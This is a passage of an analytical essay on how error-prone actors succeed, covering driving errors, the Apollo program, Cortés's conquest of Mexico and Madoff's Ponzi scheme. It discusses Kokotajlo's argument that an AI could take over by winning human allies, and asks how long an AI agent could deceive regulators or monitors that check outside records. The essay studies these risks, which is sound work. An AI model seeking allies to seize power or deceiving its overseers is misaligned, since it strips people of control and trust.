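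The two sets of numbers are compatible if almost every error is harmless. If a driver gets 1% of decisions wrong but only one decision in ten billion is fatal, then one error in 100 million is fatal. The essay and its critics therefore disagree mainly about why so few errors are fatal.

Several commenters credited the quick correction of errors. A driver who drifts out of the lane sees the line and steers back within a second, and one confused by something ahead slows down, which gives more time to correct the next error. One commenter recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to detect and correct it. That rate is higher than cockpit observers saw on most flights, but their findings agree with the explanation.

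Others credited the roads and the cars. Police in the United States record around six million crashes a year and about 40,000 deaths, or roughly 150 crashes for each death, so even drivers who fail to correct an error usually survive. The long fall in the death rate is stronger evidence. The United States had about 24 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921, about 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2022. By the essay's method, the drivers of 1921 made one fatal error in about 400 million decisions. The death rate has since fallen by a factor of 18, and drivers' brains have not improved that much. Better licensing and drunk-driving laws explain some of the change, but much of it must come from seat belts, crash barriers, stronger cars and faster medical care.

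Designers sometimes give up precision to make errors less dangerous. One commenter noted that test drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crashed more often, because it was too easy to make an extreme movement by accident.

Another objection is that people keep only the jobs they can do safely. The forum discussion *Reliability is way more important than people realized* includes the argument that employers have reshaped work over 150 years or more to make mistakes less deadly, so a comparison based on existing jobs makes humans look more reliable than they are. A participant replied that people seem able to become reliable at almost anything. Both could be true, since becoming reliable at a new task often includes redesigning it. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that if humans are more reliable only because of their training and procedures, and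 AI systems can't use these, an employer should still prefer the humans.

### Apollo

Driving consists of millions of short tasks that can each go right independently of the rest. Apollo, the American program that landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, was closer to a single long plan. It had many steps that nobody could undo, and the people who ran it made grave errors.

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed capsule on top of a rocket when a fire broke out. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died. The review board suspected a spark from faulty wiring but could not identify it. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed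 the test as hazardous and had no fire or medical teams standing by.

The Apollo 1 fire began with a fault in a wire, but it killed the crew because the plan for the test was wrong. Using pure oxygen had seemed safe because astronauts had flown in it for years on the Mercury and Gemini missions. In the autumn of 1966, Hilliard Paige, an executive at the contractor General Electric, wrote to the manager of NASA's Apollo spacecraft office to warn that those successes were a poor reason to be relaxed about fire. NASA went ahead with the test. After the deaths, NASA did not fly a crew for more than 20 months. In that time, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and changed the cabin air at launch to 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen.

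Jim Lovell made a slip on Apollo 8 in December 1968, while sighting stars to check the spacecraft's course on the way home from the Moon. He meant to enter the code for star 01 but selected program 01, which prepared the computer for launch. The computer then replaced its data on which way the spacecraft was pointing with data for a rocket on the launch pad. The display and a warning light showed the crew almost immediately that something was wrong, and they told Houston. Lovell spent about 25 minutes turning the spacecraft until he could sight Rigel and Sirius and then entering the correct data. He had time to do this because the spacecraft was coasting and no engine firing was due.

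Margaret Hamilton, who led the MIT team that wrote the flight software, later recalled that her young daughter had crashed a simulator in the same way before the flight. Hamilton wanted to add a safeguard to the program, but her superiors said astronauts were too well trained to make such an error. They allowed the team to add only a note to the documentation, telling crews not to select program 01 in flight.

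The error behind the Apollo 13 accident of April 1970 went unnoticed for about five years. Beech Aircraft, which made the spacecraft's oxygen tanks, had fitted the heaters with safety switches designed for 28 volts. In 1965 the main contractor, North American, told Beech that ground equipment at the launch site would supply 65 volts. Beech did not change the switches, and reviewers at Beech, North American and NASA all missed the mismatch.

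It did no harm until the month before the flight, when technicians could not empty one tank after a countdown rehearsal. Workers had jolted this tank in 1968 while removing it from another spacecraft, probably loosening the tube used to fill and drain it. The technicians ran the heaters for about eight hours to boil off the oxygen. The high voltage welded the switches shut, and the temperature inside probably reached about 1,000°F (540°C), which damaged the insulation on the wires. The gauge read no higher than about 80°F (27°C), so the technicians saw nothing alarming. Managers discussed the tank's odd behavior and decided to fly with it, and Lovell, the mission's commander, agreed.

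Two days into the flight, about 200,000 miles from Earth, an astronaut switched on the fans in the tank. The wires sparked and the tank burst. The damage also drained the other oxygen tank, and the main spacecraft lost its supply of power. The review board blamed "an unusual combination of mistakes" and "a somewhat deficient and unforgiving design".

No one had caught the error, but the crew survived because they had a second vehicle. The lunar lander had its own oxygen, batteries and engine, and flight controllers had already worked on using it as a lifeboat after a training simulation for an earlier mission. Engineers on the ground worked out how the crew could clean the lander's air with the other vehicle's filters, which were the wrong shape for the lander. Lovell and his crew also copied the alignment data into the lander's computer before shutting down the main one.

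Apollo had many other spares. The computer that steered the Saturn V rocket had three copies of its main logic circuits and took a majority vote, much as in von Neumann's scheme. During Apollo 13's launch, one of the second stage's five engines shut down about two minutes early, but the rocket still reached orbit because the other engines burned longer. Spares were less useful where a single event could destroy several at once. Apollo 13's two oxygen tanks sat side by side, and for the next mission NASA added a third in a different part of the spacecraft. NASA also tested the rocket and spacecraft in flight without a crew before the first landing, then sent up four crews to rehearse parts of the mission.

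All this was expensive. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the cost of Apollo at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. At its height, the program employed about 400,000 people. They could ask one another questions, report faults and call in outside experts, which conspirators can do only at the risk of exposure.

### Late, over budget and finished

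Apollo met its most famous target, President Kennedy's promise of a moon landing before the end of the 1960s. Most large projects miss at least one of their targets. In *How Big Things Get Done*, the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner (2023) report that of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, only 47.9% came in on budget or better, 8.5% were also on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

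These figures do not directly measure errors because, as Flyvbjerg has long argued, promoters often understate costs on purpose to get projects approved. We can also learn little from them about projects that collapsed before anyone could compare the results with the promises. Still, the database includes thousands of bridges, railways, dams and computer systems whose planners got the cost, schedule or benefits wrong, and whose owners finished them anyway by spending more, taking longer or settling for less.

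Apollo's managers set aside money for mistakes from the start. By most accounts, NASA's engineers estimated in 1961 that a Moon landing would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and NASA's head, James Webb, told the government to expect about $20 billion, which still turned out to be too low.

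## The conquest of Mexico, 1519–1521

Apollo's managers could plan for mistakes partly because nobody was trying to stop them. Hernán Cortés, a minor Spanish nobleman living in Cuba, had enemies in both Mexico and Cuba. In early 1519 he sailed to the mainland with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and he soon set out to seize the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000 where Mexico City now stands. The city surrendered in August 1521 to Cortés and a far larger army of Indigenous allies. Before then, he and his captains made at least six blunders or gambles that could have ended the expedition.

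The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because most of the record comes from the winners, and men who were asking the crown for rewards had little reason to list their mistakes. The familiar story of an emperor who meekly gave in to the newcomers comes mainly from a letter Cortés wrote to his king, according to a Kirkus Reviews review of a book by the historian Matthew Restall.

### Six escapes

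Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, appointed Cortés to lead the expedition and then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway. On the Mexican coast he founded a town, Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz, and had its new council elect him captain. According to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, an encyclopedia article, this took him out of Velázquez's jurisdiction and put him directly under the crown. Some of his own men saw it as rebellion. He then destroyed his ships so that nobody could go home. The quarrel didn't ruin him at once because Velázquez needed more than a year to land an army in Mexico, and by then Cortés was living in Tenochtitlan.

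Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had never conquered, attacked the Spaniards on their way inland. The Spaniards survived the first battle in poor shape, and a larger force attacked the next day. According to HistoryNet, retreat was the best military option, but Cortés could not retreat because Velázquez would probably have had him executed, and the Totonacs, his first local allies, would have deserted a leader who looked weak. The Tlaxcalans could perhaps have destroyed him, but their leaders had their own reasons to make peace and join him against the Aztecs.

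In November 1519 Cortés led his men along a causeway into Tenochtitlan, where the inhabitants could cut off his escape by removing a few bridges. The emperor, Moctezuma, received them as guests. Within days or weeks Cortés used the killing of some Spaniards on the coast as a pretext to take him hostage. Restall thinks Moctezuma was a shrewd strategist who hoped to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule. For some months the city supplied its occupiers with food and gold. But the Aztec nobles resented the arrangement, and in March 1520 Moctezuma told the Spaniards that his gods had decreed war.

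Governor Velázquez's army landed that spring under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. It was about twice the size of Cortés's force. Cortés marched to the coast with most of his men, surprised Narváez in a night attack and persuaded the defeated soldiers to join him. They were his largest reinforcement of the war.

But dividing his force hurt Cortés. He had left his lieutenant Pedro de Alvarado in Tenochtitlan with a garrison of no more than 120 men according to the encyclopedia article, or 200 according to Kokotajlo. During a religious festival that Cortés had approved, Alvarado's men massacred the Aztec nobility. Historians do not know whether Alvarado feared a revolt or saw an opportunity. The city's people rose up and trapped the garrison in its palace. The Spaniards held out until Cortés returned in June, but he led his whole army into the same palace, and the Aztecs besieged them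 all. Moctezuma died there, killed either by stones his own people threw or by his captors.

With food and water running out, the Spaniards fled on the rainy night of June 30, 1520. They had built a portable bridge to cross the three gaps that the Aztecs had cut in the causeway, but it jammed in the first. *La huida y la derrota* (Battcock, 2020) compares the early accounts of who raised the alarm, which variously name a woman fetching water, a woman selling food and a man on his roof. Men fell into the lake with their gold, and those behind them crossed on the bodies. The survivors lost most of the treasure, the cannons, nearly all the guns and the royal hostages Cortés had hoped to bargain with.

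The sources disagree widely about how many died in the flight. Cortés reported 150 Spaniards and 2,000 Indigenous allies. Vallen (2020), in *La memoria española de la Noche Triste*, points out that Cortés presented the flight as a tactical retreat, since both his enemies and his allies might have seen a defeat as weakness. Francisco López de Gómara, who wrote the history of the conquest for Cortés's son, gave 450 and 4,000. Juan Cano, who was there, gave 1,170 and 8,000, including some who died on the march that followed. Francisco de Aguilar, another survivor, said half the army was lost.

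The rest survived for two reasons. According to one early account, the Aztecs stopped to gather the spoils and recover the dead, and did not press the pursuit that night. Tlaxcala then took the survivors in. The Aztecs offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept it. If those leaders had prevailed, the expedition would almost certainly have ended.

Cortés spent the next ten months rebuilding. Smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's force, killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and many others on both sides. Ships from the Caribbean brought men and supplies, some of which Velázquez had meant for Narváez. A shipbuilder among the Spaniards oversaw the building of 13 armed boats to control the lake. By May 1521, according to Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.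 The wide ranges suggest that nobody counted carefully, but even at the low end of the range for Indigenous warriors, the Spaniards made up only about 1% of the attackers.

The Spaniards and their allies still nearly lost the siege. At the end of June, Cortés's captains pressed for a general assault on the city center. By his own account, which shifts the blame onto others, he doubted the plan but gave way. His men advanced without properly filling a gap in the causeway behind them, and when the Aztecs counterattacked, the retreating soldiers crowded together at the water. The Aztecs captured dozens of Spaniards and sacrificed them. Their priests predicted that the besiegers would be destroyed within about eight days, and many of the allies went home to wait. When that time passed and the Spaniards were still there, the allies came back. The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered on August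 13.

### Why none of the errors was fatal

Cortés was not especially good at avoiding errors or at noticing them early. In June 1520 he had already heard about the uprising in Tenochtitlan when he returned to the city and was trapped there. If his account of the last assault is true, advice from colleagues did not reliably help either. He survived because the Tlaxcalans twice replaced what he had lost, and Velázquez did so by accident.

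His enemies also made serious mistakes. After reading a long history of the war, Kokotajlo listed some of them in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. The Aztecs let the Spaniards cross the causeway instead of ambushing them on it. They tried to take captives for sacrifice when killing would have been safer. They learned quickly about cannons and night attacks, but only by losing battles, and they never made full use of long pikes against horsemen. He added that no one should expect the Aztecs to have made no mistakes. The empire was slow to unite. Some subject cities stayed loyal, some waited, and some changed sides more than once.

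All this fits the earlier model of open war, except that Cortés's own reserves ran out, or nearly did, in the summer of 1520. After that, he depended on strangers being willing to supply new ones, which he could influence but not control.

His survival may also have been unlikely. If the expedition had a 50% chance of surviving each of the six crises, its chance of surviving them all was one in 64. If it had an 80% chance each time, the overall chance was about one in four. It is unclear from the record of the campaign which figure is closer, because a lucky expedition and a robust one would leave much the same record if they won.

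### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he had encountered among people who think about AI risk, that one actor can take over the world only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. On this view, an AI that starts out in a laboratory with little money would need godlike powers to take over. He offered three conquerors as counterexamples. Besides Cortés, they were Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

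Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors had only a modest edge in technology, since armored men still died and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, and concluded that something else must have contributed. He guessed that it was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests and their victims had had no chance to acquire. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

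In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades people to obey. The conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals may become allies too. On this view, an AI would not have to fight all of humanity. Some humans with AI advisers might defeat others, and the advisers might end up in charge.

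An actor of this kind could survive many errors, as long as it kept enough of its supporters convinced after each one that it was still likely to win.

### Disease

EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* gives a strong version of the objection about disease, that the epidemic left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. Kokotajlo answered the objection by arguing that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that even if it had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

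One critic replied that a society that has lost 90% of its people differs from an intact society a tenth of the size, because its chain of command has collapsed. Kokotajlo thought the losses at the time were closer to half, and said the key question was whether, without the epidemic, people would have allied with the Spaniards or obeyed them. He came to believe that Cortés had well over a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%.

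Kokotajlo based that estimate largely on the narrative by William Prescott, an American historian of the 1840s whose influence modern specialists have worked hard to escape. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, says that writers in Prescott's tradition made resourceful Europeans the main actors and gave Indigenous people secondary roles. A reader had warned Kokotajlo that Prescott's book was a poor guide. He replied that the newer books sounded more tendentious, though he planned to read some of them.

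The timing of the smallpox epidemic matters for the narrower question of errors. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the break with Velázquez, the battles with Tlaxcala, the seizure of Moctezuma, the massacre and the flight, so it cannot explain how the expedition survived these first five crises. The epidemic may explain much of the victory that followed. The weakened city still held out for months, so it is too strong to say that its people were "unable to defend themselves".

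### The allies

Historians now also object to the question of how a small group of Spaniards beat huge empires. Dyck writes that scholars spent centuries asking it and that it is misleading. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Restall has come to regret even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards. HistoryNet summarizes Restall's view of Cortés as "a mediocre captain" with incredible luck who survived a civil war among other people.

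This weakens the claim that 500 men with a modest advantage conquered an empire. Perhaps 100,000 people did it, most of them with good local knowledge and old grievances. Kokotajlo can accept this, since he thinks takeovers work by winning allies. He thinks the important fact is who ended up in power. The Spaniards broke their treaties and came to dominate their former partners, and he asks why no local ruler managed to do the same to them.

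Critics doubt that the Spanish were in control so soon. One commenter argued that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two fairly new and hugely unpopular empires by relying on local forces, and had much less success against the Maya, who had no single center to capture. The Spanish gained control of most people only much later. Kokotajlo answered that a society is in effect conquered once it loses its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. That is a sensible test for AI, but it is hard to apply to Mexico because it requires knowing when resistance became hopeless.

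Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, but Cortés lost control of it within a few years. The king appointed him governor in 1522. Cortés soon marched to Honduras to punish a rebellious captain, lost many of his soldiers over nearly two years, and returned to find other men running Mexico. He never recovered his former power.

### The expeditions that failed

Three successes are weak evidence about the odds of success if many others tried and failed, a problem known as survivorship bias. Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases unfairly and wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. He also argued that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within about thirty years could hardly be a coincidence, and he had predicted from the first two that there would be a third before he found Afonso. But a search for another success could find one even if failures were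 common.

Asked at the 2020 talk about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that "a half dozen to a dozen" parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate would be between 14% and 25%. His guess was offhand, though, and this rate leaves out smaller conquests that succeeded.

Narváez led one of the failures. In 1528, eight years after Cortés beat him, he landed in Florida with about 400 people. He marched inland with some 300 of them and sent his ships along the coast to meet him at a harbor, but the two groups never met again. His men found no gold and made no lasting allies. Hungry and under attack, they ate their horses, built five crude boats and tried to follow the coast to Mexico. Narváez disappeared at sea. Four of the men who had marched inland reached Spanish settlements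 in 1536.

Cortés had also deliberately cut himself off from his ships. He survived this decision because he was marching through densely settled farmland, among states that could feed an army and were ready to fight an empire they hated. Narváez made a similar error in a place where no state like Tlaxcala would take him in.

Alvarado, who was responsible for the massacre, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534 with about 500 Spaniards and a large force of Indigenous people, many of them enslaved. Dyck, reviewing a history by George Lovell, describes a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes in which many of the Indigenous recruits died. Alvarado then learned that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had arrived first. He sold Almagro most of his army, reportedly for 120,000 gold coins, and went home. The king forgave him and made him governor of Honduras. In the repeated-tries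 formula, the chance that a failure would end the campaign was low for Alvarado, but not for the people he had taken with him.

Afonso's record is also more mixed than the essay suggests. He lost Goa within months of first taking it in 1510 and had to capture it again. In 1513, by which time Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan, he failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the way into the Red Sea.

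The failed expeditions matter because the successes are consistent with very different odds. If a dozen expeditions each faced six crises and had an even chance of surviving each one, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one survived all six. With an 80% chance in each crisis, that figure would be 97%. Narrowing that range would require counting all the expeditions that set out with similar hopes, including those that vanished before anyone wrote about them. The record of fraud has the opposite bias, because the schemes that become famous are the ones that collapsed.

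## Bernard Madoff's fraud

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, ran the largest Ponzi scheme ever discovered. The operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones and tells them that the payments are profits. Madoff said he began in the early 1990s, but prosecutors later traced the fraud back to the 1970s. It lasted until December 2008 even though he made many mistakes, some of which people had reported to the authorities years earlier.

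### How the scheme worked

Madoff's firm also had a genuine business buying and selling shares for other brokers. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock market and served on advisory committees of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the industry. On a separate floor, a small staff handled money for private clients and for "feeder funds", which collected money from their own investors and passed it to Madoff.

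Clients believed Madoff used a strategy called a split-strike conversion. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, described it in a submission that the SEC later released as an exhibit. The investor buys 30 to 35 shares that together track the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. The investor then sells call options, which caps the gains if the index rises a lot, and buys put options, which limits the losses if it falls. Between those limits, the investor's returns follow the share prices, so the strategy should make money in good months and lose some in bad ones.

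Madoff bought no shares for these clients. He kept their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it. His deputy, Frank DiPascali, admitted in 2009 that the staff had made up the trades afterwards, using past share prices to produce whatever profit Madoff wanted. This gave them time to correct mistakes. At the trial of five other employees, DiPascali testified that when outside accountants asked for a record that didn't exist, the staff printed one, cooled the warm paper in a refrigerator and threw it around the office to make it look used.

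Shortly before the collapse, clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. Most of this was invented profit. A client who deposited a dollar in 1992 and received a fictitious 10% a year would have had $4.60 on paper by 2008. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee, put the deposits that clients never got back at about $17.5 billion. Within two months of the arrest, Markopolos had estimated the true losses at $15 billion to $25 billion, The Washington Times (2009) reported. Picard has since recovered more than $14 billion, much of it from people who had taken out more than they put in.

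### Errors in plain view

The returns were implausibly steady. Markopolos counted seven losing months in fourteen and a half years, the worst of them a loss of about half a percent. The American stock market lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002, and nobody who owned shares in the way Madoff described could have avoided losses altogether. Reporting such steady returns was reckless, because the scheme could not survive a close look, but it was not exactly a slip, since the steadiness attracted clients.

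Madoff also claimed far more trading than he could have done. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) includes a comparison by experts from FTI Consulting of some of his clients' paperwork with official records. Two funds under one manager had supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle on March 14, 2005, but Madoff's whole firm had reported trades in only about 136,850. His paperwork for another fund, Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on January 26. That was almost 400 times the 90,200 recorded for his firm by the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of brokers' shareholdings, and most of those 90,200 probably belonged to the firm's genuine business.

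The options trades were even less plausible. Employees of one investment firm worked out from public information that the exchange did not handle enough options for Madoff's strategy, and that he could not have found anyone to take the other side of so many private trades. Madoff's staff also made careless errors. Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant who worked for Picard, later found trades they had dated to days when the markets were closed.

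Madoff also gave examiners inconsistent answers. In 2005 he told SEC staff he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He said he had stopped using options in January 2004, although his firm sent Fairfield Sentry confirmations of options trades in 2005. In May 2006 he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market's next move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

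### The warnings

Markopolos sent the SEC versions of his case in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. He titled the last one "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He later told Congress that the agency could have stopped Madoff in 2000, when the fraud was "under $7 billion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*.

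In a November 2005 email to the SEC, Markopolos allowed a slight chance that Madoff's returns were real and came from front-running, the illegal practice of trading just ahead of a customer's large order. He also asked about a reward for informants. Peter Lamore, who had examined Madoff's firm earlier that year, took this as a reason for doubt. Lamore (2005), in *RE*, an email exchange with colleagues, called Markopolos's report "a fishing expedition" by someone who knew less about Madoff's operations than the examiners did. Lamore admitted to having been "a bit spooked" by talk of a Ponzi scheme, but felt much better after reading the analysis.

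Others besides Markopolos doubted Madoff. The SEC's inspector general told a Senate committee that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and knew of two 2001 magazine articles that questioned his returns (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). Many private firms had also looked into Madoff and decided it was unwise to invest with him.

Few of these firms seem to have told the SEC. The agency got the analysis of Madoff's options trades only because its examiners found the emails while inspecting the firm whose employees had written them. An anonymous informant who did write to the SEC had first withdrawn more than $5 million. People who notice an error in a secret plan can often protect themselves without trying to stop the plan, so such errors are less dangerous to the plotter than they seem.

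### What the SEC checked

The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations that involved Madoff's advisory business. Two of the five, both in 1992, concerned the same suspicion. In all five, the staff could have consulted records that Madoff did not control.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | What the staff did about outside records |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme | Took copies of DTC's records from Madoff instead of asking DTC |
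| 2004, Washington | A hedge fund manager's complaint | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005, New York | Another firm's internal emails | Asked Barclays bank, which reported no recent trades, and left it there |
| 2006, New York | Markopolos's report | Learned that Madoff held no options on the date they asked about, and left it there |

In 1992 the staff discovered that the associate had placed all the money with Madoff. They made sure that the associate's customers got it back, but they did not ask where Madoff had found it. Kotz thought it could have come from Madoff's other clients.

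The Washington examiners looked for front-running because that was their area of expertise, although the hedge fund manager's complaint did not mention it. They said the trading data would take too long to review. Their managers then moved them to a project on mutual funds, and nobody went back to finish the examination.

The New York examiners were also looking for front-running, and they learned about the Washington examination from Madoff himself. They concluded that he was not front-running, but never found out how he made his returns. One examiner guessed that Madoff had unusually good information about orders in Europe. When they asked to visit the feeder funds, their supervisor refused, apparently fearing a lawsuit if the funds withdrew their money after a visit.

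The 2006 investigators spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He gave them his account number at DTC and assumed they would check it. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office. Nobody asked DTC about his trades, and the main result of the investigation was that he had to register.

### Why the errors went unpunished

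If the five inquiries had been independent and each had a 50% chance of exposing Madoff, he would have had about a 3% chance of getting through all of them. With a 20% chance each, he would have had about a one-in-three chance. But the inquiries were not independent. After Markopolos's 2005 report arrived, a senior New York official said its claims were "some of the same issues we investigated", according to testimony in an SEC exhibit. The earlier examiners had not settled those issues, but their colleagues were reassured that someone had looked into them.

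The errors were therefore correlated. Few of the examiners seriously considered that Madoff might not be trading at all. When examiners caught him in a contradiction, they generally asked him to explain it and accepted the answer. Kotz found no evidence that bribery or personal connections, including a romance between an SEC official and Madoff's niece, had influenced them. He described the teams as relatively inexperienced and their planning as poor.

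When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him, and some invested as a result. Each failed inquiry thus strengthened the scheme, whereas the defenders in the earlier example of repeated tries learned from each attempt. Investors also had little chance of repeating the most telling check because, as FTI noted, the feeder funds, their advisers and their auditors had no right to see the official trading data. They could rely on Madoff's own auditor, David Friehling, but he ran a tiny practice in a New York suburb and later pleaded guilty to fraud. Two of the complaints had questioned his independence, but the examiners did not look into it.

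### What ended the scheme

Madoff's fraud collapsed because clients withdrew their money, not because of his errors. He nearly ran out of cash in November 2005, the same month that Lamore was dismissing Markopolos's report. According to prosecutors, the bank account held about $13 million, and withdrawals of about $105 million were due over three days. Madoff's staff got through the week by borrowing against a customer's bonds. If the examiners had visited the feeder funds that summer and alarmed them, as the supervisor feared, the scheme would probably have ended then.

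By June 2007 Madoff was short of money again, according to a timeline by Markopolos in Regulatory Compliance Watch. Markopolos inferred this from a feeder fund's prospectus, which offered investors three dollars of borrowed exposure for each dollar of their own.

The financial crisis of 2008 ended the scheme. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, investors needed cash. Many of Madoff's clients still trusted him, but their accounts with him were among the few that had apparently not lost value. By early December, according to the SEC's complaint, clients had asked to withdraw about $7 billion. The bank account that held their money had contained more than $5 billion that summer, but Madoff had only a few hundred million dollars left. On December 10 he confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and the FBI arrested him the next day. He pleaded guilty in March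 2009 and was later sentenced to 150 years in prison.

A Ponzi scheme like Madoff's owes more than it has, so it fails whenever enough investors ask for their money at once, however well the operator forges the paperwork. The operator also never reaches a point where he has succeeded and can stop lying. A plot that needed only five years of secrecy would have ended long before Madoff ran out of cash. His case is good evidence that an error-prone plotter can keep a secret for a long time, but weaker evidence about whether such a plotter can use that time to achieve something difficult.

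### How many frauds stay hidden

We know about Madoff because he was caught. Frauds that are never discovered don't enter the record, while successful conquests do, so the record makes fraud look riskier than it is.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until 2001, when a scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, destroyed its reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and the new auditors all went through the clients' accounts looking for similar fraud.

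Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, and compared how often they came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If, for example, frauds came to light at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of the others, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three, assuming that both groups had cheated equally often and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients. The extra scrutiny surely missed some, so ordinary scrutiny would catch an even smaller share.

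Their actual estimate is also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Depending on how they define fraud, it ranges from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. They calculate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court can rule on intent.

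The estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches a third of frauds would be too low if Andersen's clients had been less honest than other companies to begin with, because that alone would have brought more of their frauds to light. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found Andersen's clients no more likely than similar companies to have to correct their accounts.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases of ordinary workplace fraud from 143 countries and territories. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that the typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, that 43% of cases came to light through a tip, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown,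 reports that a third of the frauds lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 in the first group and $1.12 million in the second.

This pattern is close to what a constant risk of discovery would produce. If half of all frauds end within 12 months, the risk is about 5.6% a month. At that rate, 29% would end within six months, 3% would last more than five years, and only one in 65,000 would last 16 years. Madoff's fraud lasted at least that long. He may have been very lucky, but his risk of discovery was probably much lower than average. An employee who steals works among honest colleagues who may report the theft, but Madoff owned the firm, and the colleagues who knew most were his accomplices.

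The ACFE's cases include only frauds that somebody caught, so the typical fraud may last much longer than 12 months. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only a third of frauds at large companies come to light. If the same were true of workplace frauds, most would never be discovered. The 43% figure also doesn't measure how often tips work, because it leaves out tips that investigators ignored, such as the ones about Madoff.

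### Watchers who expect deception

Most of the people who failed to catch Madoff thought he was honest. Someone who assumed he was lying would have asked DTC about his shares, and at any time from 1992 one reply would probably have ended the fraud. His case is therefore better evidence of how long an AI agent could fool unsuspecting banks, suppliers and regulators than of how long it could fool people whose job is to catch it misbehaving. A company that monitors its own AI agents can record what they do and check it against outside records, without asking the agents for an explanation.

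Suspicion was not enough to catch Madoff, however, because the examiners in 2004 and 2005 suspected him of the wrong crime, front-running. Front-running would have explained his steady returns, so they had less reason to look for a stranger explanation. Even after they ruled it out, one of them moved on to another theory in which the trades were real.

Outside records have gaps, too. On some days, Fairfield Sentry's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills. Investors can hold this short-term government debt through foreign institutions outside the SEC's reach, so an examiner who had checked one of those days might have learned nothing.

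Expecting deception also produces false alarms, which do harm. Examiners who questioned an honest firm's clients could start a run on it, as the New York supervisor feared. In 2009 the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and its staff had to decide which to take seriously.

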